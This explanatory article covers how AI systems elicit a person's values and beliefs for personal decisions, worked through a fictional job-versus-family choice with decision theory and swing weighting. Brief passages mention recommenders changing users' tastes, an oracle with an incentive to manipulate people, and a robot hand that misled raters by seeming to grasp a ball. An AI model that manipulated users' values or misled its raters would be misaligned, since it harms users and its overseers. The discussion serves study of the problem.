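# How AI systems elicit and represent a person's values and preferences for decisions without a single correct answer

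## Decisions whose right answer depends on the person deciding

Elicitation means asking a person questions to learn their values, preferences and beliefs. Doctors do it when the better of two treatments depends on the patient, and financial advisers do it before suggesting how much risk to take. AI systems now do it too. It matters most for decisions that have no single right answer for everyone, such as whether to change career or where to live. Even an adviser who knows every fact about the options in such a decision cannot recommend one without knowing something about the person. A person's profile is whatever a system stores about their values, preferences and beliefs, as numbers, rules or text.

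AI systems face this task because people ask them for advice and because developers build some of them to act on a person's behalf. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined roughly 639,000 conversations with Claude, the company's language model (an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation, ask questions and summarise the answers). In about 6% of the conversations, people wanted to know what they should do in their own lives, and 26% of these concerned work and career. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing health, careers or relationships with the model GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69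 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would buy and sell, and AI agents then closed 186 deals for them without checking back. One employee's agent judged his taste correctly but did not know that one snowboard was enough, and bought him the same one he already owned.

### Ana's decision

Take a fictional person, Ana, who can move to a distant city for a better-paid job or stay near an ageing parent. Closeness to family matters to Ana when she picks a job, a flat or a holiday, which makes it one of her values: a value is something a person treats as important across many situations. A preference is narrower. It ranks particular options or outcomes, for instance this job over that one. Ana also has beliefs about how things are or will be, such as how interesting the new work will turn out. Her values do not fix her preference by themselves, since she values money and absorbing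 work too, and the two options serve these values unequally. Suppose the options score as follows, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

| | Income | Family time | Interest of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Staying | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

To get from six scores to a choice, Ana needs a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The simplest such rule is a weighted sum:

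U = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are an option's scores on income, family time and interest, and each weight w is how much that attribute matters to this person relative to the others. The weights add up to 1. If Ana's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, moving gets 0.36 + 0.08 + 0.14 = 0.58 and staying gets 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.10 = 0.62, so she should stay. With the same scores but weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, moving gets 0.65 and staying 0.57, so she should go. If the weight on interest stays at 0.2, the recommendation changes once the weight on income passes about 0.43, only slightly above 0.4, and Ana can't work out from facts about the two jobs whether her own weight is above or below that.

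So far the outcomes have been certain, which in life they rarely are. The standard remedy is expected utility, and Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, sets it out as a procedure. The person takes one option, lists the outcomes it could lead to, judges how much value each would bring and how likely each is, multiplies value by probability and adds up the products. The same steps follow for every other option, and the rational choice is the one with the highest total:

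EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

In this formula, p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the person takes option a, and u(o) is that outcome's utility. Ana's 0.7 for interest might be the average of two equally likely outcomes, absorbing work (0.9) and routine work (0.5). Under the first set of weights, moving has a utility of 0.62 if the work is absorbing and 0.54 if it is routine, and the average is again 0.58. Even if she were certain that the work would be absorbing, moving would only have the same utility as staying.

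Villiger treats these utilities as real psychological quantities that give rise to preferences. Economists more often start from the preferences and treat utilities as a summary of them. On either view, the weights have to come from Ana.

### Why there may be no single correct answer

The simplest reason the right answer can depend on the person deciding is that people can weigh the same considerations differently. Ana's two sets of weights could belong to two sisters with the same job offer and the same parent, who agree on every score but choose differently, and neither need have made a mistake. Not all weights are acceptable, though. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) points out that someone can calculate flawlessly from mad values, and that we would not ordinarily call the result rational. But there is a wide range of sane weights, and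 the calculation can't determine which of them a person should have.

A deeper difficulty concerns the calculation itself. A weighted sum always makes one option better than the other or the two exactly equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that some pairs of options fit none of these relations. Her starting point is the small-improvement argument, which she takes over from earlier philosophers. It has three premises:

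1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. Under the third premise, something is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good either. Chang's example is a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, described so that neither is better. A $1,000 raise would improve the legal career, but it doesn't seem that the legal career must then be better than the philosophical one. With a weighted sum, by contrast, if Ana's two options had scored the same, any raise would have decided between them.

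Chang argues against the view that one career must be better or the two equal, and that we just don't know which. Someone comparing a cup of coffee with a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would be better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what the drinker could be ignorant of. Chang concedes that a sceptic can accept this for tastes but not for careers, where our authority over our own judgments is weaker, so she adds a more abstract argument. A large enough raise would make one career better than the other, and a large enough pay cut would make it worse. If a single dollar can never turn the worse career into the better one, there must be a salary in between at which it is neither better nor worse. The careers cannot be equal at that salary, because 50 cents more would then make the first career better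 and 50 cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would turn it from worse to better.

Chang argues that such options can be comparable, though many philosophers conclude that they are not. Suppose Mozart is neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less, nor equally creative. Now imagine a sequence of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so the two are comparable. If so small a difference cannot make comparable artists incomparable, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the sequence, including Michelangelo. Mozart and Michelangelo must then stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls parity, or being "on a par".

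Both arguments move in tiny steps, like the puzzle about how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, and a critic may answer that "better" is simply vague. In a later essay Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, which is why she argues against that explanation separately in the 2002 article. Philosophers have not settled the dispute; Villiger still lists ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and a fourth relation as live accounts of hard choices. The difference matters for a program that asks questions. If Ana is ignorant of something, another question might help her find it, but if moving and staying are on a par, she could answer every question truthfully and completely and the program would still have no ranking to report.

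Parity leaves Ana's values as they are, but some choices change the values of the person deciding. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. The model case is Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physics of colour but has lived since birth in a black-and-white room. She learns what red is like only when she leaves. An experience is personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Having a first child, Paul's main example, is usually both. A childless person who compares imagined parenthood with life without children is assigning parenthood a value she cannot know, and Paul concludes that a choice made on that basis is not rational, whichever option she chooses.

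Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa's *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) argues that new experiences resemble old ones, so we often know enough to estimate how likely we are to find them good or bad. That seems right for a decision like Ana's, since she may have lived away from home before and can reason from that. The argument helps less with the personal kind of change. Suppose Ana moves when her weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a few years of phone calls instead of visits shift them to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Moving was the right choice by her old weights but the wrong one by her new weights. Philosophers disagree about how much the new weights should have counted when she decided. Villiger regards this as a normative question that AI cannot settle, even if it predicts the change accurately.

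The last reason is that people can disagree about probabilities they cannot check. A person can look up some probabilities. Villiger's example is the chance of an allergic reaction to shellfish, roughly 3%, which a diner can find before ordering. Ana can check rents and train times in the same way, but not how long her parent will stay well. Her belief about that is a hard-to-test belief, meaning a belief about how things are or will be that the person cannot check before having to decide, or ever. There may well be a true answer, and Ana may know it in ten years, but she has to choose now. Two people with identical weights who differ over such a belief can each choose sensibly and still make different choices.

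### Asking, inferring and predicting

A system can build a profile of Ana by asking her, inferring her preferences from what she has done, or predicting them from the group she belongs to. The last two methods save her the trouble of answering questions, and much commercial software relies on them.

Inference from behaviour rests on the idea that choices reveal preferences. A streaming service watches which films a customer picks and finishes, and recommends more like them. This works tolerably for films, but Villiger observes that prediction gets harder as the options grow less alike: a choice between a film and a play is harder to predict than one between two films, and a choice between a film and cleaning the bathroom is harder still, because people leave few records of such choices. Ana has probably never before chosen between a salary and a parent. The records are also ambiguous, since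 someone who finds tennis and football on a par and commits to tennis will go on choosing tennis, exactly as if she had always preferred it. A recommender can also become more accurate by changing what its customer likes, since people tend to like what they see often. According to the entry on utility extraction on the online forum LessWrong, many of these methods also assume consistent choices, which people often do not make. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen devised algorithms that treat inconsistent choices as random deviations from a "true" utility function, which assumes that such a function exists.

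Group-based prediction infers a person's preferences from attributes such as age, sex, education and income. In medicine, researchers have proposed a "patient preference predictor" that would use the preferences of similar patients to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. A more recent proposal adds the patient's own emails and posts. Villiger objects that when the choice is unlike any the person has faced before, these personal data mostly place them in a narrower group, so the prediction still relies on other people's values.

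Language models have made it easy to predict how a group will answer, because a developer can instruct one to respond as, say, a woman in her thirties. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested six models this way on two US surveys. They treated each respondent's 100 answers as a point and measured the distance from each real respondent to the nearest generated one and to the nearest other real one. To focus on the people the models matched worst, they divided the 95th percentile of the first distance by the 95th percentile of the second. A ratio of 1 would mean that the generated respondents came as close as a new sample of real people. The models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the other. A simple generator that drew every answer independently from the real distribution did better, at 1.16 and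 1.25, though it had access to the real answers. The ratio applies to populations and doesn't measure how well a model predicts a named individual's answers, but it suggests that predictions from demographics work worst for people whose combination of answers is unusual for their group.

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports the most direct comparison of how well language models predict people's answers with and without interviewing them. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had language models answer survey questions in their place. Models based on the interviews were about 85% accurate, while models based on demographics alone were about 70% accurate. These figures are relative to how well the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later, so 100% would mean that the model matched people as well as they matched themselves. This is a substantial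 gain from a two-hour interview, but the test covered questionnaires and short tasks, and reproducing someone's survey answers is much easier than knowing whether she should leave her parent for a better job.

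## Telling values and hard-to-test beliefs apart from testable claims

Ana might say that a two-room flat in the new city rents for €1,200 a month, that the new firm will last at least five years, and that being near her parent matters more to her than pay. A program that treats all three statements alike will eventually correct one it should have left alone or accept one it should have checked. The statement about rent is a testable claim, meaning that evidence available before the decision could confirm or refute it. The statement about the firm's survival is a hard-to-test belief, and the one about being near her parent expresses a value.

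| | Testable claim | Hard-to-test belief | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Flats there rent for €1,200" | "The firm will last five years" | "Being near my parent matters more than pay" |
| Who or what has authority | Records and measurements | Nobody yet, though evidence counts | Ana |
| What counts as an error | A mismatch with the record | Incoherence, or ignoring evidence | Misdescribing what she cares about |
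| What may properly change it | Better data | New evidence or a better argument | Her own reflection and experience |
| What a system should do | Look it up | Record it with its uncertainty | Ask |

Anyone can check the rent against current listings, so Ana's opinion about it carries no more weight than a stranger's. If the listings show €1,500, she was wrong and the system should tell her.

No listing shows whether the firm will last. Evidence such as the firm's accounts or the failure rate of similar firms bears on the question but does not settle it. If Ana puts the chance of five years at 80% and a careful friend puts it at 60%, neither has made a demonstrable mistake. Ana would have made one if she gave the firm an 80% chance of lasting five years but only a 70% chance of lasting three, since any firm that lasts five years also lasts three. A system should point out that kind of mistake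 and otherwise store her probability with her reasons. Tools such as scoring rules can help people state these probabilities carefully. Whether a claim belongs in the first or second column also depends on the deadline. If Ana can wait until the firm publishes its accounts in March, the claim that it made a profit this year becomes testable.

Ana has authority over her values, but she can misdescribe them, often by stating as a value something that rests on a fact. The philosopher Schurz, in *Hypothetical value judgements*, calls a value derived if it follows from other values by reasoning about means and ends, and fundamental if it does not. Suppose Ana says that she must live within an hour of her parent. If she wants to arrive quickly in an emergency, the one-hour limit is a derived value, and a new train line could give her good reason to change it. If she wants to drop in for coffee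 without planning, the train may not help. A system can find out which reason she has by asking whether the limit would still matter if she could get there quickly from further away.

A system can record a person's value without endorsing it. Schurz repeats the sociologist Max Weber's 1917 point that saying a person holds a value is a descriptive claim, which evidence can support or undermine. "Ana puts her parent before pay" is a factual claim about Ana. It may be false because the program misunderstood her, or because she was tired and said what she thought a good daughter would say. Ana is the best source on her own values, though her answers can vary with the wording of the question.

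A preference such as "I'd rather stay" doesn't fit into a single category because it depends on both values and beliefs. If Ana would rather stay because she has overestimated the rents, the system should give her the correct figures and ask again, since her preference might change even if her values don't.

Language models do not reliably separate recording what a person believes from checking whether it is true. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but the models gave it 28 percentage points less often when X was false. With "I vaguely remember" in place of "I believe", the gap was 50 points. In 43% of a sample of written reasoning, the models mainly checked whether X was true.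 When they did this with a false statement, they answered correctly 25% of the time, against 76% otherwise. Telling the models not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81%, averaged over four verbs of belief. The experiment used single exchanges and statements whose truth was clear, so it doesn't show how a model would treat Ana's belief about the firm. Still, it gives developers a reason to have models record beliefs and check them in separate steps.

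In small models, utilities can also affect beliefs. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), researchers asked models for a probability based on some evidence, then varied only the payoffs and the wording of the decision. The models' stated beliefs shifted once payoffs appeared, as if a higher salary could affect how long the firm will last. Earlier evaluations found the largest models fairly coherent.

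### Why choices alone cannot do the sorting

A system can't in general work out Ana's beliefs and values from her choices, even if she never makes a mistake. Suppose the thing she is unsure about is whether her parent will stay well over the next five years. Decision theorists call each way the world might turn out a state. Here are two profiles of Ana, one confident about her parent's health and one worried:

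| | Parent stays well | Parent falls ill | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confident profile: probability** | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Utility of moving | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Utility of staying | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| **Worried profile: probability** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Utility of moving | 1.12 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Utility of staying | 1.04 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

The worried profile comes from the confident one by replacing the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.5 and 0.5, and multiplying the utilities in the two states by 1.6 and 0.4. (A utility above 1 is harmless, since the scale is arbitrary.) For any option with utilities u₁ and u₂ in the two states,

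0.8u₁ + 0.2u₂ = 0.5(1.6u₁) + 0.5(0.4u₂)

This holds for any u₁ and u₂, so every option has the same expected utility under both profiles, including options nobody has offered Ana yet. A bet on her parent's health would not tell the profiles apart either. In the confident profile she thinks illness is unlikely, while in the worried profile she thinks it is as likely as not but expects that what she does would matter much less to her if her parent fell ill.

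The method works for any number of states. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the general version, which he credits to the economist Edi Karni. One chooses any positive number a(s) for each state s, multiplies the state's probability by a(s), and divides the utilities in that state by a(s).

Σ p(s)u(s) = Σ [p(s)a(s)] × [u(s)/a(s)]

In Ana's case, a(s) is 0.625 if her parent stays well and 2.5 if not. When the new probabilities don't add up to 1, dividing each by their sum fixes this without changing how the options rank.

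Both profiles fit Ana's past choices, and either can predict what she will do on her present beliefs, but they can lead to opposite advice when she learns something new. Suppose a doctor who knows her parent well puts the risk of illness at 20%. If the confident profile is right, Ana already believed this and should still stay. If the worried profile is right, her probability of illness drops from 50% to 20%. Moving then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1.12 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.904 and staying 0.8 × 1.04 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.872, so she should move.

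### What restores the distinction

Economists and philosophers know this as the problem of state-dependent utility. It arose from a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. If a person's preferences among uncertain options satisfy Savage's postulates, there is a utility function and a set of probabilities such that the person ranks the options by expected utility. The probabilities are unique only if the utility of an outcome is the same in every state, so the theorem doesn't show how to infer beliefs from choices alone, although it seemed to. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *State-Dependent Utilities* that the inferred probabilities depend on what one counts as a constant outcome. If the states are exchange rates, for instance, a fixed sum in dollars isn't a fixed sum in euros, so two observers can infer different probabilities from the same choices if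 one treats the dollar sum as constant and the other treats the euro sum as constant.

The standard example comes from a letter to Savage by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Mr. Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and a decision theorist wants to learn from his bets how likely he thinks it is to succeed. Baccelli works through four ways in which her death might change what money is worth to him:

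- If he would become more cautious, his bets imply different beliefs depending on the size of the stakes.
- If he would turn ascetic and prefer less money to more, his bets make an impossible event look likelier than her death.
- If nothing would matter to him any more, he won't pay anything for a bet that pays only if she dies, and Savage's method puts the probability of her death at zero.
- If he would enjoy everything half as much, he satisfies all of Savage's postulates and the method still gives the wrong answer. A Mr. Smith who thinks the chances are even will bet as if success were twice as likely as failure.

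The last two cases are the troubling ones for a system that watches choices, because nothing in the choices shows that anything is wrong.

Savage replied by redescribing the outcomes, so that "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded" are different outcomes. Baccelli objects that Savage's method then needs preferences about impossible options, such as one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Some theorists stop trying to separate probability from utility and use only their product, which is enough to predict many choices. Others, following Jacques Drèze, study people who can influence the event in question, but this doesn't help with Mr. Smith, who can't influence whether the operation succeeds.

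Baccelli favours a different kind of question, which goes back to Karni and David Schmeidler. The system tells Ana the probabilities, so that her own beliefs don't affect her answer, and asks her to compare outcomes that include the state. For example, it might ask whether she would rather live nearby while her parent is ill, or toss a coin between living nearby while her parent is well and living far away while her parent is ill. On the confident profile she would choose the sure outcome, which has a utility of 0.50 against 0.375 for the coin toss. On the worried profile she would choose the coin toss, by 0.54 to 0.20. Her answer therefore distinguishes the two profiles, which no real choice could do.

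Enough such questions reveal Ana's utilities in each state, and her real choices then reveal her probabilities. Her real choices alone establish only each state's probability multiplied by the difference in utility between the options there. This product is 0.04 in favour of moving if her parent stays well, and 0.08 in favour of staying if not. If the hypothetical questions show that the differences in utility are 0.05 and 0.40, dividing by them gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the differences are 0.08 and 0.16, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. The method requires her hypothetical and real choices to agree within each state. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) keeps this condition in its generalisation of Karni and Schmeidler's result. The method can't fully recover Mr. Smith's beliefs if nothing would matter to him any more in one of the states, though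 it can show that this indifference is the reason.

Ana's answers to these questions can't be checked against her behaviour, because nobody can ever choose between having a healthy parent and having a sick one. Baccelli concludes that a complete solution has to let preferences extend beyond choices. A system could instead ask Ana directly how likely she thinks illness is, which is simpler but also relies on what she says.

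In practice, choices provide little information for separating a person's beliefs from their values. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) tests a model in which beliefs and utilities affect choices under uncertainty only through expected utility. The estimates of both from the choice data were very uncertain, and their errors were correlated because a change in the beliefs could offset a change in the utilities.

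Researchers can also infer a person's values by assuming or modelling their beliefs. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that infer preferences from sequences of choices. In the largest application they know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Assuming roughly accurate beliefs probably does little harm there, because travellers often know the roads they use, but it would be a poor assumption about a job Ana has never had.

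Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, show what can go wrong when a system ignores people's mistaken beliefs. In an earlier experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but viewers thought it had grasped it and gave it a good rating. Given the viewers' beliefs, a system could attribute that rating to grasping, which is what they valued. Lang and Forré treat a rating as a sum over features, where each feature contributes the strength of the person's belief that it is present multiplied by how much they like it. If the beliefs are known, the system can calculate how much the person likes each feature, provided the features they believe are present vary enough. If Ana thought that every well-paid job she had rated was interesting and every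 badly paid one dull, her ratings could not show whether she cared about pay or interest.

### When the person may also be irrational

So far Ana has chosen in line with her beliefs and values. Real people also procrastinate, panic and misjudge, so a system also doesn't know how well their choices reflect their beliefs and values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, a complete policy π. The observer must find the pair (p, R) that produced it, so that p(R) = π.

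Their first theorem says that for any policy and any reward function there is a planner that turns one into the other. They call the proof trivial, since one can always define a planner that produces π whatever the reward. Some of the pairs that fit Ana's behaviour perfectly are absurd:

- She cares about nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless.
- She is perfectly rational, and what she wants in each situation is to do exactly what she does.
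- She always does what she wants least, and what she wants least is what she does.

Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when too many fit, favours the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Adding a short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward") to any pair that fits produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The absurd pairs come close to this minimum because they add only a few short instructions to the policy. A sensible account of Ana must add much more, such as how strongly each bias affects her and in which situations. Simplicity also can't be used to separate a sensible pair from its mirror image, in which Ana wants the opposite of everything she seems to want and is bad at getting it in just the way that produces the same behaviour,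 because reversing both parts takes hardly any extra code.

The result has weaknesses. What counts as "simple" depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one. They also argue informally, but do not prove, that every sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. Nobody would seriously believe that Ana hates everything she pursues, but people rule out such accounts using assumptions that observation did not give them, which is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's point. They call these normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and argue that humans must share some of them because people often agree about who is being irrational.

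The assumptions matter most when both accounts are plausible. Ana might turn the job down out of loyalty to her parent, or out of a fear of change that she wishes she didn't have. Asking her helps only if the system assumes that a calm explanation is better evidence of what she wants than a hasty refusal. Her explanation is also behavior, so for the same reason the system needs assumptions to interpret it.

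In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of an action that fits two different combinations of beliefs and values. Alice holds a very strong hand at poker and calls, though Bob has been betting confidently. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer who could see the steps of her reasoning, and knew what each one referred to, could tell which explanation was right. Her behaviour in other hands might also help, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people who interpret it that way already rely on many normative assumptions.

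A weaker requirement is that an adviser improve a person's beliefs and leave their values alone. Armstrong's *Oracle AI*, a short forum post, proposes this for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle would be rewarded for making people's beliefs on the question more accurate while their values stay the same, or nearly so. If it were rewarded for strict accuracy instead, it could give a correct but useless answer in terms of the positions of atoms. If it were rewarded for how people react, it would have an incentive to manipulate them. Armstrong adds that since his proposal would make a safe oracle much easier to build, the line between beliefs and values is probably hard to draw. This is more a hunch than an argument, but the identification results above support it.

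One commenter on the post said that beliefs are the contents of a person's map, and values are what the person wants the territory to be like. Another doubted that the brain contains any function that assigns numbers to states of the world. A system advising Ana can use the first commenter's distinction without settling that doubt. It has done its job if it tells her the real rents and she changes her mind about moving, but it has failed if it changes her mind by repeatedly calling family duty childish, even if every fact it gave her was correct.

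### The objection that facts and values are entangled

Some philosophers think the sorting fails for a deeper reason: facts and values cannot be separated. Hilary Putnam's best-known example was the word "cruel". A historian who calls a king cruel both describes and condemns him. Putnam denied that the word can be split into a neutral description and a separate expression of disapproval, because someone who didn't share the concern behind the word would not know which new cases it applied to. Ana uses many such words. She may call the new firm "ruthless", her sister "selfish" and her present flat "decent".

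Richard Rudner argued in a 1953 paper that scientists make a value judgment when they accept a hypothesis. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, he reasoned, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we rightly demand more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. If Rudner is right, even the entry "rents there are €1,200: checked" depends on a value judgment about how much checking was enough.

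Schurz, who defends the independence of scientific justification from such values, answers that experts can give conditional advice: if you accept this end, then this is the means, and these are its side effects. The end comes from the person they advise. Showing that a means would achieve the end isn't enough to recommend it, since knocking a hole in the wall would also let in fresh air. For Ana, the advice might be that if being near her parent matters more to her than pay, she should stay, and this will cost her a certain sum each year. She can accept the factual part of this advice even if she rejects the value it assumes.

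A system can sort what Ana says even if some words don't split neatly into fact and value, as long as different parts of what she says can be corrected in different ways. A court file or a newspaper can settle whether the firm dismissed 200 people last year. Whether that makes it ruthless depends on what Ana expects of an employer, and she may revise that expectation after thinking about a friend's bankruptcy. Even if Putnam is right that "ruthless" has no exact neutral synonym, the system can still look up the dismissals and ask Ana whether they make the firm ruthless.

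A system can record a probability or a range instead of simply accepting or rejecting a claim, but Rudner's point still applies because the system must decide when to stop checking. That should depend on how easily an error could change Ana's decision. With her original weights, staying scored only 0.04 higher than moving. Since income has a weight of 0.4, an error of 0.1 in the income score for moving would close the gap. If a mistake about rents could cause an error that large, the system should check rents carefully. If staying led by 0.3, last year's average rent would be accurate enough.

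### Sorting a mixed sentence

Suppose Ana says of the new city, "That city is not safe." A system would lose most of what she meant by treating this as either a factual claim or a value. If it treats the remark as a factual claim, it will produce crime statistics and perhaps tell her she is wrong, and if it treats it as a value, it will record that she dislikes the city.

Part of the sentence is testable. The police publish figures for recorded burglaries and assaults, usually by district, and the system can compare the area where Ana would live with the one where she lives now. Another part is hard to test: how much crime goes unrecorded, whether the district will get worse over the next five years, and how likely Ana is to become a victim of crime, given that she would often come home late. On these questions, the system should ask for her estimate and reasons, and may offer evidence, without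 marking her answer right or wrong. The rest is up to her, including which harms matter most to her, how much risk she would accept for better pay, and whether being afraid on the way home is bad in itself, even when the danger is small.

To find out how much each part contributes, the system can ask Ana what would change her mind. If she learns that the district has fewer assaults than her own and says, "Then I was wrong about it," most of her objection rested on a testable claim. If she says that the figures leave out unreported crimes, she is relying on a hard-to-test belief. If she believes the figures but would still hate walking home there at night, the system should correct the crime rate in her profile and keep the dislike. If she can't say which it is, the system should store her objection in her own words and mark it as unsorted, because a guess could later be mistaken for something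 she said.

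## Structured questions that turn preferences into numbers

Once a system has checked Ana's facts and recorded her hard-to-test beliefs, it still needs numbers that only she can supply: how good each outcome is for her and how much each attribute counts. Decision analysts and health economists developed the standard question formats for this long before language models existed. Every format needs scales whose ends mean something definite. Suppose Ana's run as follows, which produces the scores she had at the start:

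| | Worst (0) | Best (1) | Moving | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per year | €30,000 | €80,000 | €75,000 (0.9) | €50,000 (0.4) |
| Days a month with her parent | 0 | 20 | 4 (0.2) | 18 (0.9) |
| Interest of the work | Dullest job she would take | Most absorbing she can imagine | 0.7 | 0.5 |

### Direct rating

The quickest method is to ask for a number directly. Interest has no natural unit, so the system asks Ana to rate how interesting several jobs are on a scale from 0 to 100. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the UK's Government Analysis Function, recommends ranking the options before rating them, because people repeat rankings more reliably than ratings. The best job gets 100, the worst gets 0, and Ana places the others so that equal distances represent equal differences in preference. A rating of 70 then combines how interesting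 she thinks the job is with how much she values that level of interest, so the system can't tell whether she has misjudged the job or is expressing her taste.

For income, the system can separate the two by asking Ana which salary is the midpoint, where a raise from €30,000 to that salary would be as welcome as a raise from it to €80,000. If she says €55,000, a straight line from worst to best fits and her scores stay the same. If she says €50,000, that salary scores 0.5 instead of 0.4, and €75,000 scores about 0.92 on a straight line from there to the top. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, moving's lead over staying then shrinks from 0.08 to 0.04. Analysts call this method bisection, and *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) uses it to work out the shape of people's value curves. Some people find intermediate levels hard to value. In the pilot for *Treatment preferences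 in spinal muscular atrophy*, respondents resorted to spacing the levels evenly, and the researchers simplified that part of the survey.

The system can also ask Ana to rate how important each attribute is to her. If she gives income 8 out of 10, family time 8 and interest 4, dividing each rating by the total of 20 gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. According to *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020), such ratings regularly lead to distorted results. Ana may also not find them easy to give. In *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025) found that people who rate themselves often pick an end or the middle of the scale, and that such questions are no simpler for them than tasks with real payoffs.

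### Why a weight needs a range

Ana's 8 for income doesn't refer to any particular amount of money. A British government guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, illustrates this problem with the example of buying a family car. Most buyers would call safety highly important, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should have little effect on their choice.

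The same mistake can reverse Ana's recommendation. Suppose 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 are the right weights for the scales in the table, so staying wins by 0.62 to 0.58. The system then changes the income scale to run from €50,000 to €75,000, the two salaries on offer, so staying scores 0 on income and moving scores 1. If Ana still rates income at 8, moving gets 0.40 + 0.08 + 0.14 = 0.62 and staying gets 0 + 0.36 + 0.10 = 0.46. Moving now wins, although neither Ana nor the jobs have changed. Since the new scale covers half as much money, income's rating should fall from 8 to 4. Ratings of 4, 8 and 4 give weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and staying wins again, by 0.575 to 0.525.

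People do not make this correction by themselves. In the two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), importance ratings did not change when the range did. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, in *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives*, suggest that people have a plausible range in mind when they rate importance and see no reason to revise that range because the list of options has changed. The ratings would then be usable if the system knew each person's range, but von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights elicited over other ranges.

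### Swing weighting

Swing weighting makes the range part of the question. The system asks Ana to imagine a job that is worst on everything: €30,000, no days with her parent and the dullest work she would accept. Which single attribute would she most like to raise from worst to best? She picks income, and that swing gets 100 points. She then judges the other swings against it, and gives 60 points to going from no days to 20 and 40 points to going from the dullest work to the most absorbing. Dividing by the total of 200 gives the weights:

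w₁ = 100/200 = 0.5, w₂ = 60/200 = 0.3, w₃ = 40/200 = 0.2

Moving then gets 0.65 and staying 0.57. Because each weight applies to a stated range, the system can convert the weights into euros, which Ana can judge more easily. A swing of €50,000 has a weight of 0.5, so €1,000 is worth 0.01. A swing of 20 days has a weight of 0.3, so one day a month is worth 0.015, or €1,500 a year. If Ana moves, she gains €25,000 and more interesting work, which she values at €4,000, but loses 14 days a month with her parent, which she values at €21,000. The net gain is €8,000, which is equivalent to moving's lead of 0.08. If €1,500 seems far too little for a day a month with her parent, she should change her points.

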